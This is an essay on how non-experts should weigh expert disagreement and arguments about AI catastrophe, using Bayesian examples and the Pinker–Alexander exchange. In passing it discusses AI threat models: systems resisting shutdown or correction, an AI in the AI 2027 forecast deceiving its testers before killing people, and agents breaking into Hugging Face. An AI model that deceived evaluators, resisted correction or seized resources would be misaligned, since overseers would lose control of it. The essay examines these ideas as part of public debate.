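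This rebuts the idea that a danger can't be serious if the experts disagree about it, but it does less to support the warnings. If people understand their machines too poorly to promise safety, they can't be sure of disaster either, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement does not establish their thesis. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also loose. Thermonuclear war is itself a catastrophe, and few critics of AI risk would deny that a hostile superintelligence would be one too. They deny that anybody will soon build a superintelligence, or that it would be hostile. A closer comparison would be to ask the physicists how likely a war was, and their answers would probably have varied widely.

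Elsewhere on the same website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects warnings from prominent scientists and cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading AI conferences. Of these, 48 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Citing such a survey is consistent with sending people to the arguments. Someone who has not read the arguments has only other people's standing to go on, and the survey gives her a good reason to start reading. Once she has worked through the arguments and is confident she understands them, she should not count the survey again.

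### When a field's consensus can be beaten

People who favour epistemic modesty question the advice to judge for oneself, asking why a reader should trust her own verdict over that of people who know more. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that whether she should depends on the field, and especially on whether anyone who spots a mistake there gains by correcting it.

Yudkowsky uses the stock market as his example of a field that outsiders can't beat. Investment firms pay people with physics doctorates large sums to find mispriced shares, and those people soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who finds a mispriced share can profit by trading it, and the trade helps correct the price. If Yudkowsky thought he had spotted a bargain among heavily traded shares, he would doubt his own judgment before the market price.

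Yudkowsky was willing, however, to disagree with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. Outsiders could not overrule them, and could not profit from knowing better, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. A mistake could therefore last for years. He took his view from economists' blogs, such as Scott Sumner's, having seen some of the bloggers' earlier predictions come true and followed their reasoning as best he could. The bank then changed course under a new governor, and Yudkowsky reports that real growth rose to 2.3% after a period of decline.

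The story is weaker evidence than it appears. A commenter on *Inadequate Equilibria* pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, against 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment never rose above 5.6%. Another said he would have sided with Sumner without understanding any of the economics, because economists with good records held that view. Yudkowsky himself found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan. A real test would need a case in which argument and standing supported opposite conclusions.

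It is easy to come up with a reason why everybody else has missed something. A third commenter described a plan to buy new iPhones on release day and resell them in Argentina. He thought the opportunity was still open because few people both spoke Spanish as he did and were willing to queue at three in the morning. An Argentine replied that import duties, taxes and customs fees probably wiped out the profit.

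Yudkowsky warns of this danger in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he says that people who look for signs that a field is broken will find them whether or not it is. He once read so many attacks on string theory that he stopped trusting theoretical physicists to predict a new kind of particle. When experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. If the particle had been 90% likely to exist at the outset, the odds would still have been close to even by then, and physicists found it in the remaining tenth of the range. He also lost money betting against a friend who expected faster progress in AI than he did.

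Yudkowsky argues in the chapter that picking the right side in an existing dispute takes far less work than making a discovery. This is the chapter's most relevant claim for a reader choosing between Hinton and LeCun. He compares picking a side to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, and making a discovery to winning it. He expects most people to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, but to take sides between experts often. Rather than relying on the arguments alone, he advises taking sides when one can follow the arguments reasonably well and also see strong outside signs of who is right, such as successful predictions.

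His test of incentives gives a mixed result for AI. Nobody can make money by being right about extinction, and it would come too late for anyone to learn from it. Researchers' opinions about catastrophe are therefore more like the Bank of Japan's policy than a share price, and it would not be astonishing if many of them were wrong. But the people who sign warnings work under the same conditions, so a reader cannot use the test to determine which group is mistaken.

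### How accurate the reader has to be

Choosing which expert to trust is easier than evaluating an argument, but people still choose badly. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. A reader, whose errors are independent of the expert's, starts with even odds that a particular argument is sound. She judges it unsound, then learns that the expert endorses it.

His endorsement multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The effect of her own verdict depends on how often she is right. If she is right 95% of the time, she rejects 5% of sound arguments and 95% of unsound ones, so her rejection multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The combined odds are 4 to 19, so she should give the argument a 17% chance of being sound. If she is right only 60% of the time, the numbers are the same as for Huemer's two instruments, and she should give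 the argument a 73% chance of being sound even though it seemed to her to fail.

| How often the reader is right | Credence that the argument is sound, from her verdict alone | Credence once she learns that the expert endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 73% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The argument completely screens off the expert's opinion only for the infallible reader in the bottom row. The endorsement moves a reader who is right 60% of the time by 33 percentage points, and one who is right 99% of the time by 3. Huemer's advice to go by the experts is therefore good for readers who often misjudge arguments, and Yudkowsky's advice to go by the argument is good for those who rarely do.

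Most people do not know how accurately they judge arguments, and a false argument can be very persuasive. Rejecting an argument also does not show that its conclusion is false. A reader who correctly rejects LeCun's remark about biology has lost a reason to feel safe, but she has not learned that AI will be dangerous.

### Whether a judgement replaces its evidence

The calculation used the reader's verdict and how often she is right, but not what she noticed in the argument. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) examines a thesis that would justify leaving this out. It holds that once a person has judged a question on some evidence, the fact that she made the judgement screens off that evidence, meaning the evidence has no further bearing on the question. In the same way, if a detective already knows that a suspect was at the scene of the crime, finding his fingerprints there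 has no further bearing on his guilt. Yudkowsky's principle is the reverse, that the evidence screens off the judgement.

The thesis has some appeal. A sensible person's judgement is evidence for everybody else, so it seems it should be evidence for her too. But if she counts both the judgement and the reasons that produced it, she counts the reasons twice. She avoids this if she lets the judgement replace the reasons.

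Weatherson argues that several well-known positions depend on the thesis, most clearly the equal weight view of Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On this view, people should give an equally good judge's conclusions the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a $70 bill and each add a 20% tip. One makes his share $42 and the other makes it $45. On the equal weight view, the friend who got $42 should then be about equally confident in both answers. But he can see that half of 70 is 35, and that a fifth of 35 is 7. The two judgements may cancel out, but the calculation still supports $42, unless he is somehow not allowed to use it once he has made a judgement. Lewis's advice to Adam about the oak needs the same prohibition, since Adam may not go back to the shape of the leaves after averaging his opinion with Beatrice's.

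Weatherson thinks the thesis is false, partly because of a medical case. Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift, concludes that a patient in some discomfort probably needs a certain drug. Further tests would rule out conditions in which the drug would harm him. Doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious, and Helen has no reason to think she is an exception. If her judgement were her only evidence, she should correct for excess caution and prescribe the drug without the tests. That would be terrible medicine, because the symptoms still show that the drug might harm him.

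He also argues that if Helen's judgement replaces the symptoms as evidence, a regress follows. A new judgement, based on the fact that she made the first, would replace it in turn, and she would soon have no evidence left. A defender might reply that a rational person's judgements stay the same under this kind of reflection. Weatherson answers with a baseball forecaster who knows that he is slightly overconfident, so that when he feels 75% sure of a result he should be 73% sure. Only credences of 0, 1/2 and 1 need no correction, but the right credence in a win for a much stronger team is high without being certain. A defender could instead allow only one round of replacement, but Weatherson finds this arbitrary. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit has excellent grounds for insisting that it holds four pieces, whatever an equally clever friend says.

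In his later book *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson says that philosophers have this principle backwards. His wider position is controversial. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it extreme and finds it hard to believe that there is nothing good about following standards that it is rational for you to accept.

Weatherson is most convincing about fruit and restaurant bills, where anyone can see that the evidence settles the matter. A reader who doubts that an AI would resist being switched off has no such calculation to point to, but she can judge how reliable she is likely to be from what she noticed in the argument. Someone who is right about 60% of arguments overall may be right 99% of the time when she finds an arithmetic error or a contradiction that she can show to other people, as Yudkowsky did with Jaynes's algebra. When an argument merely strikes her as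 far-fetched, she may do little better than chance. A reader who dismisses superintelligence because it sounds like science fiction should therefore give considerable weight to experts who take it seriously. She has more reason to keep her view if she has found a definite gap in an argument, such as LeCun's point about biology.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into an argument

Judging the arguments works only if experts can state their reasons. In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans classify kinds of expertise using tacit knowledge, "knowledge that we have but cannot explain", and they think much of what experts know is of this kind. An expert might therefore rightly reject an argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. A reader who compared only the two sides' arguments would then leave out some of his best evidence.

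In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans argue that people acquire a scientific community's tacit knowledge only through social interaction, so more reading won't supply it. Some of that knowledge, they argue, is physical skill in building and handling equipment. Their central category is contributory expertise, which American Scientist (2008) describes as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take a full part in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science.

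An outsider can gain some understanding of a science without doing experiments. Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes a game in which a tester questions a gravitational-wave physicist and a sociologist and tries to tell them apart. The rules exclude mathematical questions, on the grounds that physicists do without mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. A sociologist who passes has become fluent in the language of a science he cannot practise. But this fluency takes long contact with physicists, and most people who read about AI risk have never had such contact with AI researchers.

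People who favor judging the arguments can reply that nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has the feel for one that an experimental physicist has for a detector. When LeCun says that future machines will not want to dominate, or Hinton says that they may take control, each is extrapolating from general principles and from experience with much weaker systems. Both men can state their principles, and other people can examine them.

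This reply works better for some steps of the core argument than for others. People who train models every day probably know things they would struggle to write down about whether present methods lead to far more capable systems and whether training gives a system lasting goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were real systems, and engineers who work with such agents may have a sense of how they behave that no technical report conveys. As real systems come to resemble the ones in the core argument, this kind of experience will be relevant to more of its steps, and an outsider should give her own verdict on those steps less weight. Experience matters much less for instrumental convergence, because a careful reader can check the reasoning about means and goals without having trained a network.

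## The case for weighing critics by how well they engage

A reader who doubts that she could find the flaw in an argument can still look at what happened when other people tried. Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, described doing this in a September 2025 comment under *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). For a while he had held back from fully accepting the case that AI is very dangerous, because the arguments were complicated and he could imagine clever people convincing him even if the case were false. One thing that changed his mind, over about four years, was reading replies from critics such as the economist Robin Hanson. The critics did not seem to him to understand or address the main points.

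Arnold concedes that he has since seen critics who address most of the real points. None has persuaded him that AI is not extremely risky, but some offer other perspectives that might change how people should respond.

A reader who reads a bad reply to an argument could discount the critic who made it, so that his dissent no longer reassures her much. She could also go further and count the bad reply as evidence for the argument, but that requires much stronger assumptions.

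### Discounting the critic

Suppose that a critic who understands the core argument dissents from it 80% of the time if it is unsound and 30% of the time if it is sound. A critic who does not understand it dissents 70% of the time in either case, because most people reject a strange claim when they can't follow the reasons for it. If u is the chance that a particular critic understands, then

P(dissent | unsound) = 0.8u + 0.7(1 − u)

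P(dissent | sound) = 0.3u + 0.7(1 − u)

With u at 0.9, these are 0.79 and 0.34. A reader who starts at even odds that the argument is sound should lower her credence to 0.34 / (0.79 + 0.34), or 30%, when she hears him dissent. With u at 0.5 she should lower it to 40%, and with u at 0.1 only to 48%.

A critic's standing gives her a first estimate of u. What he writes about AI risk gives her a better one, since an eminent person may be able to understand the argument but have spent little time on it. If his reply is muddled, she should move back from 30% towards 50%. But however muddled he is, she shouldn't go above 50%, where she was before he spoke, because a critic who understands nothing gives her no reason to change her view.

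Even a critic whose opinion a reader discounts may say something worth hearing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this point about people who had lost all respect for the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker because of his remarks on AI. In a passage from the quotation collection *Steven Pinker*, Alexander tells them to treat Pinker as a black box that occasionally produces ideas, and to evaluate the ideas. If half of them are false, he adds, it is best if they are obviously false, so that a reader can reject them quickly.

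### Counting bad replies in the argument's favour

Now suppose that five critics attack the core argument independently and none of them produces an objection that the reader finds good. If the argument were unsound, each critic would have had a 40% chance of producing one. If it were sound, each would still have had a 5% chance, because readers sometimes mistake a bad objection for a good one. The likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is then

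(0.95 / 0.60)⁵ ≈ 10

which takes a reader from even odds to a credence of 91%. But if the chances were 10% and 5%, the ratio would be (0.95 / 0.90)⁵, or about 1.3, and her credence would reach only 57%.

The difference depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw if there was one. Investors should be reassured when an auditor spends a month on a company's books and finds nothing wrong, but not when a visitor glances round the lobby and sees no problems. This is awkward for Arnold, because he complained that the critics did not seem to understand the main points. People who don't understand an argument are unlikely to find its flaw, so the lower figures suit them better. The more heavily a reader discounts critics for misunderstanding, the less she can learn from their failure to find a flaw. She can still learn a little, since able people would probably have noticed and attacked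 a glaring mistake in the core argument, though they could all have missed a subtle one.

If four of the five only repeat the fifth, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. It also matters how she came to read those five, because people who fear AI may share the replies that are easiest to mock. Noosphere89 agrees with Arnold that bad replies are some evidence for the argument, but thinks various selection effects are so strong and hard to remove that the evidence is very limited.

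Anyone who counts bad objections in favour of an argument must also count good ones against it. On the more generous figures, a good objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8 to 1 against soundness. A reader who had reached 10 to 1 in favour after five failed objections would fall back almost to even odds after one good one. Whether Arnold has met a good objection depends on his standard. His better critics answer the real points but, in his view, don't show that the danger is small. He could reasonably require a good objection to do more than that, but a stricter standard is harder for any critic to meet, even when the argument is unsound. He would therefore have to lower the 40% for the earlier critics too, and their failures would count for less.

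### Signs of engagement

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which checks how well someone understands a view he rejects. It is named after Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. In Caplan's version, someone answers questions while pretending to hold the opposing view. People who do hold that view answer the same questions, and others who share it try to pick out the impostor. These judges don't know who wrote which answers, so they can't fail a critic merely for being a critic.

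Public controversies seldom allow a careful test, but a reader can ask whether people who accept the core argument for AI risk would accept a critic's statement of it. They would accept "a capable system would seek control as a means to whatever else it was aiming at", but not "the machines will turn evil". It helps if someone other than the person being tested judges the result. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who fears extinction from AI, published *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, an interview with an opponent that includes a segment headed "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test".

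A critic can state an argument perfectly and still have no answer to it, so a reader should also look for the step the critic rejects. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* rudely compares Yudkowsky and Soares to people who see spirits and complains about the "community of nerds" they come from. But it also clearly identifies a premise and rejects it, which gives readers an argument they can assess. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference whether an AI really wants anything. Whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they write, is "between you and your dictionary". The essayist answers that it does make a difference, because a system that truly wills things will behave differently from one that doesn't. A defender of their view can reply that Stockfish beats people either way. The essayist could answer that Stockfish wins only at chess, and that stopping someone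 from pulling the plug might take something closer to a will.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is more courteous but gives her less argument to examine. In his interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he put the chance of extinction by AI on a par with that of aliens landing tomorrow and called it "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of science fiction. According to Mounk, Kaplan has also argued that something like human-level general AI may already exist. Someone who accepts that AI is so capable but dismisses the risk has to reject one of the later steps, and the point about science fiction doesn't show which one is wrong. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* has a similar gap. It objects that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. This is a reasonable warning about deference, but all five steps could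 be true even if journalists are too deferential.

Explanations of why people believe in the danger have the same weakness. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng repeats his suspicion that companies use fear to shape regulation, and adds that some entrepreneurs use it to attract investors. Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. That answers the charge of insincerity well, but even if Ng were right about every company, a reader would still have to ask whether a capable system would resist correction.

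Critics meet the most demanding standard when they answer the best reply to their own objection. Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they address the worry that AI systems may behave well only during testing. A reader may find their answer too optimistic, but believers in AI risk now have to explain why examining a system's internals would fail, which the core argument alone doesn't do.

### Pinker and Alexander

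In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in the notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards put-downs and squeezes a complex issue into two sides, and he thought people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on an audience's vote. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He then set out his arguments, and Alexander answered them in his own open letter.

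Pinker first argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, extrapolating from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that he needs only an ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason to expect that to happen just short of the human level. He also grants that present systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects them to improve until they exceed human ability even at their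 weak points.

Alexander supports this with evidence that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats and primates. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in systems' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to programming. He also recalls a 2017 spoof, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is not one quantity. A snake, for example, is long but low, and a bubble has a wide surface with almost nothing inside. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and Alexander uses the example to argue that a word too vague for close comparisons can still be clear in extreme ones.

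This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can rank minds, but it shows less about how far the ranking extends. A factor that explains differences among existing AI systems may not explain abilities that no benchmark measures, such as keeping stolen resources for a year while people search for the thief.

The benchmark scores are also irrelevant to Pinker's remark about experiment. If an AI had to test its ideas in the physical world, it would have to wait for the results like everyone else, and a takeover would be slower and easier to notice. A believer could answer that an AI could run experiments too, or that people have already written down most of what it would need. Pinker weakens the point by tying it to omniscience, which the core argument does not require. On that detail his summary fails Caplan's test, because few people who accept the core argument would recognise omniscience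 as part of it.

Alexander then turns to Pinker's past sceptical predictions, the first of which he dates to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The next came in 2022, during a long email argument that Aaronson describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker was among several participants more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had shown that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

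GPT-4 could add the trophies, and Alexander says that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The record counts against Pinker's theory as well as his judgement. If intelligence were a collection of separate mechanisms, we would expect engineers to have to fix each blunder separately. Instead, many of the blunders disappeared as the models grew, and Alexander says this often happened without anyone training the particular skill.

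But Alexander also overstates what he quotes. He writes that at each stage Pinker seems to have found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Doubting that AI will improve exponentially only means doubting how fast it will improve, so Pinker could fairly reject Alexander's summary of his view.

Pinker had conceded much of this before Alexander replied. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he acknowledged that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become. He also said he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, and he found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the group that had warned about it. The first admission matters most to a non-expert, because Pinker's old doubts about capability should no longer reassure her now that he doesn't fully hold them.

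He also argues, IT之家 reports, that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Like LeCun's remark about biology, this objection misses instrumental convergence. The site notes that the scenario also assumes the AI pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else, and that assumption is a better target for criticism. Engineers train present systems to balance many instructions. A believer can say that a system with ten goals still cannot achieve any of them once somebody has switched it off. The critic can reply that one of the ten might be to accept correction and might outweigh the others, and defining intelligence won't settle which of them is right.

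Pinker also says that stories of doom do nothing about the dangers he takes seriously, which are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. For these he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. The two are closer on policy than their tone suggests, as Robbins (2026) observes in a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

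In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) replied at much greater length. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI waits until people believe they have made it safe and later kills them with biological weapons because they are in its way. This is much nearer to what believers think than the paperclip maximiser is, since the AI deceives its makers during testing and has no urge to dominate. Pinker is less careful about the date. The passage places the killing in mid-2030, but after noting that Alexander puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, Pinker remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had thought the most likely year, was about six weeks away.

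A reader might now put the chance that Pinker understands the core argument at about a half. On the earlier figures, his dissent would then lower her estimate from 50% to 40%. She would do better to weigh his dissent separately on each step of the argument, giving it almost no weight on whether AI will become very capable and somewhat more on whether the need to learn by experiment would slow a takeover.

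### Who does the judging

Another reader of the same letters might put the chance at 0.9 or at 0.1, and would probably choose the figure that fit her existing beliefs. Arnold read Hanson's replies and became more worried about AI. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, reports that conversations with Hanson and Pinker, whom he calls two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive, shifted his views "quite a bit". Arnold and Hanania may have been responding to different things Hanson said. But if the same critic can move sensible readers in opposite directions, a judgment of how well he engages depends partly on the reader.

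Loyalty makes it even harder to judge objections on their merits. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging identity-based conflict between people most concerned about the present harms of AI and people most concerned about its future risks. The conflict became visible when more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and many people who worked on AI policy objected. People in either group often decide how good an objection is before they finish reading it. The participants in a quarrel are also poor judges of it. Alexander, for example, calls Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and says that he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage.

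Partisanship weakens the second inference more than the first. Suppose a committed believer recognises only one good objection in four. For her, the chance that a critic visibly succeeds falls from 40% to 10% if the core argument is unsound, and from 5% to about 1% if it is sound. Five apparent failures should then multiply her odds that the argument is sound by about 1.6. She will probably multiply them by 10, because she doesn't know how many good objections she has overlooked.

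As one remedy, a believer in AI risk who thinks Pinker's letter misses the point could ask someone who admires it which sentence most damages the core argument, then try to answer that sentence. She could also write down what would count as a good objection before she reads a critic. If she can't think of one, the critic's failure to offer one will tell her very little.

### Critics who decline to study the case

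A critic may have sensible reasons for not reading everything that believers have written. Few chemists have studied the literature of homeopathy, and their neglect does not make homeopathy more likely to work. Similarly, a critic who thinks an argument rests on a series of dubious assumptions has no need to study its final step. Pinker gave a reason of this kind for dismissing the case for AI risk, in remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He said that the discussions had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology, and that the people involved start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another.

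A reader can't count such a critic among the five who failed, since he never really tried. His dissent still counts for something, because it shows how the case looks to an informed person who has seen the outline, and cases that look bad in outline often are bad. It counts for more if he says which assumption he doubts and why, since the reader can then check it, and he has engaged at the one point where he thought it necessary. If he says only that the whole thing is far-fetched, she has learned just his first impression. The title of the letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, on the site of Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, could mean either that the author found no good argument or that he had not yet followed the one on offer, and a reader should treat these very differently.

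The excuse also gets weaker over time. In 2010 a busy scientist could reasonably have ignored a handful of writers on the internet, but that is harder to justify now that Hinton and Bengio make the case, especially for someone who has published on the subject. Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, attacked Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* as full of misleading claims and suggested that Pinker might have concealed some errors on purpose. This account comes from Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), which takes Pinker's side. A comment on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* praises Torres for tracing quotations to their original context, but offers the kinder explanation that it must be hard for a famous professor to write a nuanced 500-page book on about twenty topics by a publisher's deadline.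 That may clear Pinker of dishonesty, but it also makes it less likely that he had studied this topic closely, so his conclusions about it deserve less weight.

Refusing a debate format is different from refusing to engage with the argument. Pinker turned down an onstage debate with an audience vote, then wrote two long replies that anyone can check line by line.

### Testing the believers

The same figures apply to people who accept the core argument. On those figures, someone who understands the argument endorses it 70% of the time if it is sound and 20% if it is unsound, while someone who doesn't understand it endorses it 30% of the time in either case. A reader who starts at 50% and hears an endorsement should move to 76% if the endorser has a 90% chance of understanding the argument, to 67% if the chance is 50%, and to 54% if it is 10%. An endorsement is therefore almost no evidence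 if it comes from a person who signed an open letter because a friend did, or who can't say why a system would resist correction.

Believers also have to be able to state their critics' views. A believer who said that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will stay weak would fail Caplan's test, because they expect its capabilities to keep growing. She would pass if she said they think people can keep very capable systems from acquiring power. Yudkowsky and Soares' remark about the dictionary is quick and memorable, but someone who thinks having a will affects behaviour will feel that they have changed the subject. If a believer excuses this because the objection isn't worth a longer answer, she has to allow Pinker the same excuse.

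## How far a convincing argument should move credence

Raymond Arnold hesitated to accept the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people convincing him of it even if it were false. Scott Alexander, who now argues that the risk is serious, once defended that kind of caution at length. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019), a repost of an older essay, begins with a friend's complaint that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that anyone who hears a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that this would be a terrible idea.

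When he was young he read pseudohistory, including *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world. The book seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. The rebuttals he then found were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted. He changed his mind several more times as he read further replies.

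Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted and their evidence looked just as overwhelming, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. Since each theory had seemed practically proven, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now gives him a good argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

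In psychology, learned helplessness means ceasing to try after repeated failure. Alexander thinks learned helplessness about arguments protects most people most of the time. Someone who would lose an argument to any politician or crooked businessman does well to reject whatever sounds weird. Responsible doctors similarly ignore exciting new studies because many of them are wrong. Even the cleverest people he knows decline to live by certain arguments that nobody has refuted to his satisfaction, such as Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation.

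Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases and gives up on it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. He evidently thinks he knows enough about AI to trust his reasoning there, but most people who encounter the core argument know far less about AI than he does.

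### The rate for false arguments

Alexander justifies his stubbornness with Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence, and he should keep the credence he started with. The rule also covers less extreme cases. Let C be the conclusion and K the event that the argument convinces this particular reader. The likelihood ratio is then

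P(K | C) / P(K | not-C)

The top of the fraction is how often such an argument would convince her if its conclusion were true, and the bottom is how often it would if the conclusion were false. Suppose she starts with a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

| Convinces her if true | Convinces her if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
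| 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |

In every row, the reader follows the steps, finds no fault and feels convinced, so she can't tell from this experience which row she is in. Even in the bottom row, she should think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

The top row is milder than Alexander's own policy. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right, whereas under Bayes' rule he would keep the credence he had, and 5% is a lot for a catastrophe. His policy also requires an expert view to fall back on. Archaeologists agree about Velikovsky, so a reader who can't judge the arguments can adopt their view. But AI researchers disagree about catastrophe, and deferring to them leaves the reader with a middling credence.

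### Arguments that somebody has selected

An argument seldom reaches a reader by chance. In *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. Various signs hint at which one. A blue stamp, for example, is more common on boxes with diamonds. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then lists above it every sign that favours B and omits those that favour A.

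Yudkowsky points out that payment determined the conclusion before the arguer looked for reasons, so the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer would list all the signs first and then write, say, that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. Her figure is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led her to a different figure.

But the blue stamp is real, whoever mentions it. In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks what a listener should make of an arguer who says only true things but leaves some out. His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two biases equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

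If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2³, or 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16. The speaker might also have decided to mention those flips only if all ten together made a heads-favouring coin more than 98% likely. The same true sentence can therefore justify a credence of 89%, 6% or more than 98%, so a listener has to take into account that this speaker chose to say it.

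The same thing happens with whole arguments. Suppose an advocate makes ten independent attempts at a case and shows a reader the one most likely to convince her. Each attempt would convince her 80% of the time if the conclusion were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is

if the conclusion is true: 1 − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1

if the conclusion is false: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

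With ten attempts, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5, and a reader who began at 5% should move to about 7.5% instead of 30%. She should move to 21% with two attempts, 11% with five, and less than 6% with twenty. If the ten attempts are versions of one idea, they will mostly succeed or fail together, so the right figure is between 7.5% and 30%.

Arguments can be selected for persuasiveness without anyone being dishonest. People pass on the arguments that convinced them, editors print the ones that read well, and writers drop the examples that fell flat. The core argument for AI risk and the best-known objections to it have been filtered this way for more than a decade, so newcomers see the versions that survived.

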